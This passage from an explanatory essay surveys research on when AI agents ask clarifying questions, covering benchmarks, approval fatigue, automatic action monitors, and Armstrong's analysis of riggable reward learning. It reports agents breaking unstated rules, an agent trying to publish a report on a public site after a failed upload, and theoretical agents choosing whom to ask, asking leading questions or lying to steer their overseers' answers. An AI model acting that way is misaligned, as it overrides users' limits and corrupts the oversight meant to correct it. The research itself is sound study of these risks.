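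DiscoBench, a mid-2026 test by researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University, measures how this affects long searches. Its 211 research tasks contain 463 ambiguous points, such as a description that fits two people or a question that contains a factual error. At each stage the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking*, the researchers tested eleven models. When given no hint that the tasks might be ambiguous, the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.8% and Qwen3.6 Max 12.3%. Removing the ambiguities raised accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model.

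Across ten models, telling the model to watch for ambiguity and ask when in doubt raised the average score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100. The average share of tasks completed correctly rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Agents that searched and then asked got past an ambiguous point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. An average task has about two such points. If the points were independent, an agent that guessed immediately at both would get through about 32% of the time, and one that searched and then asked at both about 87%. Part of the gap may arise because agents ask where the ambiguity is easy to spot and keep searching where a task is hard. The simulated user also gives a prepared clue whenever a question is useful, which real users can't always do.

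A model that rarely asks questions may still ask useful ones. Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them led to progress. *InteractComp* (2025), an earlier test of search agents with ambiguous queries, also found that agents underused their ability to interact. Forcing them to interact with the user improved their results dramatically. Over the 15 months that *InteractComp* tracked, search performance improved seven-fold while the ability to interact stayed flat.

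### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on a computer, such as setting permissions on a directory or writing a sales report. Each of the 48 tasks had seven versions. One was complete, and the others made the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do or look at) either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its input and run its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3.

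When an agent asked a question, nobody replied. Huang, Li and colleagues instead estimated how much a reply would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result for the same model, harness and task when the instructions were complete.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
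|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal tends to get stuck, and some agents then ask. Nothing stops an agent that doesn't know about a rule, so it finishes the task as often as usual but breaks the rule along the way, for instance by reading a protected profile. Since no run in the last row succeeded, the entire 3.2% comes from runs where the agent asked. At the usual success rate of about 76%, this implies agents asked in only about one run in twenty-five.

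It is fair to object to scoring an agent on a rule that nobody gave it, but the missing rule doesn't justify the low rate of asking. A new employee who came across a file of passwords while preparing a report would probably ask before opening it, even if nobody had mentioned passwords.

How often an agent asked depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A model's measured rate of asking can therefore partly reflect the harness it ran in.

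### Ask, assume or unaware

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of research questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep-research agent, and compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded. In 176 cases, the last version added information. The first version had lacked limits such as a time period or population in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

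They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests, gave the results to three agents, and sorted the responses into three groups. An agent could ask the user for clarification, state an assumption and continue, or show no sign of having noticed. A language model did the sorting, and it agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 192 responses. These are the results for one of the tests, ResearchQA, when the questions had lost all three kinds of information:

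| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Unaware | Answer score with the full question | Answer score with the stripped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before. But the reports answered a different question. In one case, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could easily miss this kind of failure because nothing in the report looks wrong.

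"Unaware" is a slightly harsh label for some of these responses. Removing the mention of a tonsillectomy makes the question broader but not necessarily ambiguous, so a general answer is reasonable. It counts as a failure because it is scored against a question the agent never saw. The label fits better when the name of a fungus species is replaced with "a fungus", since no report could cover every fungus.

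Stating an assumption didn't reliably help either. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated one lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a problem. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents may tend to do it when a question is especially unclear. A stated assumption also gives the reader a chance to catch the mistake, which the scores don't count.

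Developers have since released stronger models than most of those in these tests, so the exact rates are probably already out of date.

### Asking without uncertainty about values

A model trained to ask can look a lot like a robot in an assistance game, since both ask about an unclear request and then act on the answer. But the robot works from explicit probabilities, so when those or the stakes change, it will ask more or less often without further training. Li and colleagues say that their model keeps no explicit belief about what the user means. It responds to the conversation so far in a way that earned rewards in training. It may have something like probabilities inside the network, but we can't tell from its test scores.

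The bonus in CIGAsk pushes the model towards a fixed threshold, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. CLEAT comes closer to the robot, because it estimates the value of asking a question and compares it with the value of carrying on. However, it measures that value by a test score, and it chooses questions from a fixed list. For most tasks, a model draws up the list by naming missing information that would help complete the task. The list is unlikely to include whether the user would still want the task done if she knew its side effects.

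Nearly all of these tests concern details of a task, such as a year, an arrival time or the contents of a picture. The simulated user always has a complete and fixed intention, and the model only has to ask for it. The tests measure how a model handles underspecified requests, and a model could get a perfect score without any uncertainty about values. AM-Bench's missing constraints come closest to testing that uncertainty, because the agent doesn't know what people would object to. Agents almost never asked in those cases.

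Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that goals can turn into proxies for the signals that adjust them applies here too. Training rewards a question when the reply makes the correct answer more likely. A model that had learned to care about what the user wants would ask such questions, but so would a model that had only learned which kinds of sentence usually call for a question. The two would behave differently mainly in situations the training didn't cover.

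Two experiments could help tell them apart. Researchers could vary the harm a mistake would do while keeping the request equally ambiguous. A model that asks just as often after the change isn't weighing the stakes. They could also give an agent a complete request that would damage something the user never mentioned, and see whether it asks before doing the damage. If it does, the answer should sometimes be "then don't do it", because answers that only tell the agent which option to choose don't test whether it would stop.

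Looking inside the network could provide more direct evidence. If a model represents two readings of a request and how likely each one is, researchers may be able to find that representation, change the likelihoods and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to ask. Developers could also publish how often each new model asks about unclear requests and about clear ones. They would need to report both, since a model that asks about every request would get a perfect score on the first.

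## What a question costs, and when agents should ask

In the Tuesday meeting example, one question cost the manager 2 and settled the matter. But an agent that works for weeks makes thousands of choices and has to decide which ones to ask about before it knows which answers will matter. The cost of each question may also change as the agent asks more of them.

### Paying to see the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees its reward after every action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that sees its reward only if it asks, and each query has a fixed cost. The agent chooses an action, then decides whether to query. The reward counts towards its total either way, and the agent tries to maximise total reward minus total query costs. The model fits a clinical trial where each result requires an expensive medical test, or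 a robot whose owner has to stop and rate its work.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options whose average rewards stay the same. Its best plan is to pay to see its rewards for a while and then never pay again. If looking isn't worth the price now, it won't be worth it in the next round either, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left to use the answer.

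Working out when to stop asking is harder. Suppose an assistant must order 1,000 office lunches. Caterer A pleases the staff 70% of the time. Caterer B is new, and has a one in four chance of being a caterer that pleases them 90% of the time. Otherwise it pleases them 50% of the time, so its average is 60%. One good rating for B would raise that average to 65%, which is still below A. An assistant that considers one rating at a time will therefore conclude that a rating is no use, and will always order from A. But two good ratings would raise B's average to about 71%, and knowing for certain which kind of caterer B is would add about 50 successful lunches on average.

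Krueger and colleagues had their agent estimate how many answers in a row it would need to switch to a different option. The agent asks if their total cost is low enough compared with what it expects to lose by settling on the option it currently prefers. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled changes in cost better.

Some rewards are never worth asking about. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't change how anyone should play. Similarly, if an agent has to walk down a long corridor that forks only at the far end, it should ask only about the two places beyond the fork. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the reverse case, in which the fork comes early. Every reward along both branches then affects which branch the agent should take,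 so it should ask about them all. Since this model penalizes asking about rewards but not exploring, an agent may do best to learn where its actions lead before it asks about anything.

In the model, the answer arrives immediately and always costs the same. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person on call is also costly.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that learns by trial and error relies on later successes to make up for earlier mistakes. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, a success by the standards of most theories of learning. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of killing someone, the chance that nobody has died falls from about 37% to about 1 in 23,000.

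In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) judge an agent by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. This chance is the product of its chances in each round. The agent never observes these chances, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

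They first proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides situations into many groups, so that the mentor's answer in one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

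With further assumptions, Plaut and colleagues found a method whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Their main assumption is *local generalisation*, meaning that if two situations are similar, doing what the mentor did in one is almost as safe in the other. The agent must also know a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and this family must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some families, learning also requires some randomness in the situations that arise. The mentor must follow a fixed policy and be available in every round.

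In this method, the agent keeps several candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Before taking an action that a policy selects, the agent also looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and it asks the mentor if nothing is similar enough. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

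The agent therefore asks because a situation is unfamiliar, even if its favoured policy gives a definite answer. This usefully distinguishes it from the robots in the off-switch game, which stop deferring once they are confident. However, the agent needs a measure of similarity that tracks danger. A death cap looks like some edible mushrooms, so an agent that went by appearance could poison someone without asking. And since the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, an agent with a reckless mentor can be just as reckless.

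The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the upper limit on questions is about 100,000 in a million rounds when a single number is enough to describe each situation. If a description takes ten numbers, the limit rises to about 720,000, and the limit on regret is about 0.5, which would allow the agent a far greater risk of catastrophe than its mentor. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better.

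An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. In the paper's example, Heaven or Hell, one action leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. An agent on its own can't tell which is which without trying one, and the choice can't be undone. Some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as a success, because nothing it does from then on makes any difference. A mentor solves the problem by answering one question. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, an agent's average reward can approach its mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

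### Asking when more than one option survives

Robots that plan with a language model need a practical test for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built an early one called KnowNo. In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

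1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The developers collect a few hundred example situations, label the right option in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, they choose a threshold that the right option reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the robot asks if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, because both exceed the threshold. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl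 does, so the robot heats it without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A weaker model needs a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tests, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help 67% of the time and chose a correct plan 87% of the time, up from 62% when it never asked. In simulation, the weaker GPT-3.5 also reached 87% but had to ask 86% of the time. With PaLM 2 and a simpler way of choosing which options to keep, the robot had to ask 81% of the time to reach the same success rate.

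Ren and colleagues assume that new situations resemble the examples and that the person answers faithfully. The method also counts every failure equally, so it applies the same standard to starting a fire in the microwave as to putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. To reduce the risk of a fire, developers would have to demand a higher success rate in everything the robot does.

### Long tasks with pieces missing

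KnowNo's robot could ask someone standing nearby, but an agent that works alone for an hour may discover a gap in its instructions while its user is busy with something else. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, point out that a question then interrupts the user and delays the work, and that too many questions erode the user's trust. Their test, which Scale AI released in February 2026, measures how much agents gain by asking.

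They started with 188 complete tasks from three existing tests. TheAgentCompany simulates office work, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas requires agents to choose among many software tools. A language model split each set of instructions into separate pieces of information, then scored how much an agent would need each piece and how easily it could guess it. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces at a time, favouring those that were important and hard to guess. They ran agents on the shortened instructions several times and sorted the results:

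| Type of gap | What happened without the missing information | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, and the results varied | 94 |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeded | 70 |

They discarded cases in which the deletion had created a different but sensible task. For example, if "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users", an agent can carry out the request without asking anything. This avoids a weakness in the test by Wen and colleagues, where agents lost marks for answering a broader question as written. But the categories depend on the agents tested, so a gap that makes every agent fail one year may be benign for the next year's agents.

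The agents then tried the 285 tasks with and without a simulated user who could supply the missing pieces. An agent succeeded if at least one of its three attempts did:

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: success without and with the user | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: success without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
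| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and gained 32 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 0.8 and gained 31, so half of GPT-5.2's questions seem to have achieved almost nothing. But asking often was valuable on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 asked about one question per run and gained 22 points, and none of the models that asked less gained more than 4.

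A language model also judged the questions in runs where the agent asked at least one. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of these runs for GPT-5.2, and it found that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to ask about something important in 31% of its runs of this kind. The second figure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out the runs in which Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing.

Most models did worse on the shortened tasks than on the complete ones, even when the user could tell them everything that was missing. This seems to be partly because they asked poor questions. The most common fault was poor wording, often because the models packed several questions into one.

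### Why more questions can make things worse

Free information never hurts an ideal agent, but real agents are worse at ignoring what they can't use. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to read an incomplete bug report and question the user before a separate coding agent starts work. They used GPT-5 to remove information from real reports and to play the user, who could answer only from the original report. They compared CLARITI with other models on 250 reports:

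| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 effectively tied, with a gap of only three bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions had an answer in the original report, so GPT-5 asked roughly 1.9 answerable questions per report and CLARITI 1.1. CLARITI did as well with fewer answers because it asked about more useful things. About 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, such as what message appeared, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

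Vijayvargiya and colleagues had rewarded CLARITI for this. They had already studied 700 incomplete reports to see which kinds of information were associated with successful repairs. Information about the error had the strongest association, although the differences between categories were statistically uncertain. They also rewarded questions that a user could realistically answer. Someone who reports a bug can share an error message or run a command, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's components run. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

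The paper found that as agents asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the success rate levelled off or declined. It suggests that useless exchanges fill the agent's working text with irrelevant material, which offsets the benefit of the good answers. Another possibility is that harder bugs prompt more questions and are also less likely to be fixed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different questioners on the same tasks, which helps to separate these explanations. The agents handled simulated customer requests to shops and airlines, and a small additional model could ask the customer questions after each action. Without this model, the agents completed 15.4% of the tasks. With an untrained version, which asked 4.2 questions per task, they completed 14.9%. With a trained version, which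 asked 1.3, they completed 17.8%. These differences are small, but they suggest that bad questions themselves do some harm.

Their training method scores questions much as CIGAsk's information reward does, but without a separate bonus for asking. Asking nothing scores zero, so the method doesn't reward asking for its own sake. The simulated customer also reveals nothing in response to a vague question. Across five agents, the method raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

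### Who stops whom

These experiments all used simulated users, who never get tired of answering. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on real users from about half a million sessions with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

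| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
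| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Some of the 32% are presumably cases where Claude should have asked and didn't. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude stops at the right moments, and it acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary. Claude also did the sorting, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

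People changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely moved from giving permission beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. This avoids many questions and is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct.

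Acting first and undoing mistakes later doesn't work for irreversible actions, but these seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Sending an email to a customer was one example. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would stop about once every 125 actions. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so irreversible actions may be more common in other kinds of work.

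### Approving without looking

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Those approvals could have been correct if 97% of the actions were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were evidently willing to say no to something they had read. At some point, 62% of users had also turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

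Anthropic then tested whether people were reading the requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files.

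A refusal rate this low removes most of the value of asking. In the off-switch example with stakes of 10 and −10, acting alone was worth 2 and deferring to a perfect supervisor was worth 6. If the supervisor allows every good action but blocks only 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring is worth about 2.5. If she blocks only 5%, it is worth 2.2. An agent that treats her silence or her click as informed consent will be badly overconfident.

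The fall from 17% to 5% also means that questions have a drawback that the simpler models leave out. Krueger and colleagues gave each question a fixed penalty, and Plaut and colleagues gave the mentor a fixed policy. If people give each new request less attention, a pointless question makes a vital one later less likely to get a proper answer. An agent should then ask less often than the value of each separate answer would suggest, and save its questions for decisions where a careless reply would do the most damage.

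Anthropic responded by having a separate automatic check review each action. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

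The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their approval would have helped very little. Anthropic designed the comparison and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without supervision, but the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the artificial setting to explain easily. The check can't replace asking users what they want, though. Whether to delete an old customer database may depend on plans the user has never written down.

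### What developers tell their models

Developers can't calculate the value of every possible question in advance, so they give their models general guidance. In the October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". This is decision theory's condition for a worthwhile question in ordinary language. OpenAI recommends this approach to protect against misreading the user or being misled by someone else, for example through instructions hidden in a website. For mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood, it recommends limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

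In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also writes that it expects an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists an earlier version's rule that models should state their assumptions and ask when appropriate. OpenAI classed this rule as a guideline, a default that a user or developer can easily override. Together, these passages suggest that an agent should state its assumption and proceed when a wrong guess is easy to fix, and ask when an action would have lasting effects outside the conversation.

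Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. It handles irreversible steps partly outside the model, through an automatic check in Claude Code that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at something beyond the user's own environment. For the most serious kinds, such as sending secrets to an outside address, telling Claude to go ahead isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

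Written guidance helps only if the model notices that it is making an assumption. A separate check can stop a model that is certain it has understood. Carey wanted his small shutdown module to cover this case. But such a check can only detect the kinds of harm its designers thought of or that it has learned to detect.

A phrase like "as appropriate" leaves open how many questions are too many. Users can partly settle this by telling the agent how busy they are. Pu and colleagues added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it 300 times with each version. When the instructions said the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and its average score was 25.6 points higher than with no one to ask. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, less than half as many, and kept about two thirds of the gain (16.7 points).

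This isn't clear evidence that the model weighed the downside of asking, because its instructions told it to interrupt the executive only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong. But it was somewhat selective, asking about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and about once in every five runs when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

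## When the AI can influence the answers

An agent that decides when to ask usually also decides whom to ask and how to phrase the question. If it prefers one answer, it can use those decisions to get it. In a footnote to his 2015 paper, Armstrong listed ways a capable agent could do this. It could ask certain people certain questions, wait until someone is tired, ask leading questions, or use a word that it understands differently from the person answering.

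The AI could also choose which examples to show people. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An AI that is supposed to generalise from simple cases can therefore present whichever case supports the rule it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and type the answers itself.

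### Choosing whom to ask

An extension of the cake-or-death problem shows how much it can matter whom the agent asks. As before, the agent is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, and it can make one cake or cause three deaths. Now it also chooses one person to ask, and it adopts whichever value that person names. Of the 101 people available, 100 would say "cake" and one would say "death".

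| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Asks someone who will say "cake" | 1 |
| Asks a person chosen at random | 1.02 |
| Asks nobody | 1.5 |
| Asks the one person who will say "death" | 3 |

The agent seeks out the one person who will say "death". Its designers could make it choose at random, but then it would rather not ask, because the expected value is 1.5 if it doesn't ask and 1.02 if it does. They could also force it to ask. But suppose the agent is responsible for raising the next generation of 1,000 people, and can decide what they will be like. If it makes them all favour death, the chance of hearing "death" from a random person rises from 1% to 91%, and the expected value of asking rises to 2.8.

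As in the earlier cases, the agent gains from this only because an answer changes which value counts as correct, instead of revealing it.

### Rigged and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out the general conditions for agents that learn their reward function while they act. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed.

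The process is *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is *unriggable* if that average stays the same whatever the agent does, which is close to Armstrong's earlier conservation of expected ethics. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the world the agent is in, so that its actions can do no more than reveal which world that is:

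`P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)`

Here R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and μ is a possible world. The agent's actions affect what it knows about the world, P(μ | h), but not what would be right in each world, P(R | μ).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Banking is easier, so a child who should be a banker gets a reward of 10, and one who should be a doctor gets 1.

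| What the parents would say | The learning process is | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Find out by asking either parent |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Choose whose answer will count, without knowing what it is |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choose the career by choosing the parent |

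In the last case, the child asks the mother because that yields 10 instead of 1. It will do so even if asking her incurs a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. By the banker's standard, asking her is then worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. By the doctor's standard, asking her is worth 0 and asking the father is worth 1. The child has therefore chosen the worse option by both standards it was trying to decide between. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process will lead to it under some reassignment of the reward functions.

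An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

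Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the world has already fixed the answer, an agent can't change it on average. The reverse is true only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same best behaviour, if they allow a large enough set of possible worlds. But the construction may need strange reward functions. In the example of the parents who answer independently, the reward in a world where both say "banker" has to be one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. The agent then behaves as if it were learning about something fixed, though not necessarily something its designers had in mind.

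Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money lay one step from the start, a stethoscope lay one step away in the opposite direction, and each step subtracted 0.1. The father stood closer than the mother. An ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard. A second agent took the right career to be whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her, whether or not it did. These are their scores when the mother's answer defines the right career:

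| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | The second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

This scoring favours the second agent by definition, but the ordinary agent's behaviour in the first two cases is hard to defend under any scoring. It takes four unnecessary steps to hear an answer it already knows, and it avoids asking when both parents would tell it to become a doctor.

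### Leading questions

An agent can influence an answer without changing the person's mind. Suppose an assistant finds the budget meeting easier to cancel than the client meeting. It could ask the manager "You mean the budget meeting, right?" and get a hurried yes. It could falsely tell her that the budget figures aren't ready, so that she sincerely tells it to cancel that meeting. Or it could spend months persuading her that budget meetings are a waste of time.

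These failures need different remedies. A neutral question would undo the effect of the leading one, and telling her the truth would correct the false belief. Neither would help after the months of persuasion, because by then she would really want the budget meeting cancelled.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of question wording. They taught people the scoring rules of a driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These questions can have different answers, because winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing it even if buying the ticket was a bad decision.

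Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices towards the route that scored more points. The shift was small but statistically significant, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people. Because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the wording probably changed their answers without changing what they valued.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers easier for a learning algorithm to interpret, and their reworded questions helped it learn to drive better. In a follow-up, however, a question designed to move people towards one standard moved them significantly towards a different one, so designers can influence answers in ways they don't intend.

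AI interviewers have a similar problem. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a chatbot classified people's survey answers and asked them to confirm its classification with a yes or no. This produced more false positives, probably because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. The paper proposes showing the chatbot's classification as one choice in a list instead.

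Completely neutral questions would be less useful. *SparkMe* (2026), which evaluates AI interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or judges the person's reply. "Do you mean the budget meeting or the client meeting?" introduces new content if the manager hasn't mentioned either, but it is easier to answer than "What would you like me to do?"

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question, so there may be no prior answer to distort. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Making a choice can also strengthen a person's liking for the chosen option, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. This is a problem for an assistant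 that asks when it is unsure what someone wants, because that person may be unsure too, and its question is then most likely to shape the answer.

### Agreeing with the person who answers

An assistant can change what people believe just by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. According to *SWAY* (2026), studies have found that sycophantic models make people more confident in their current views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

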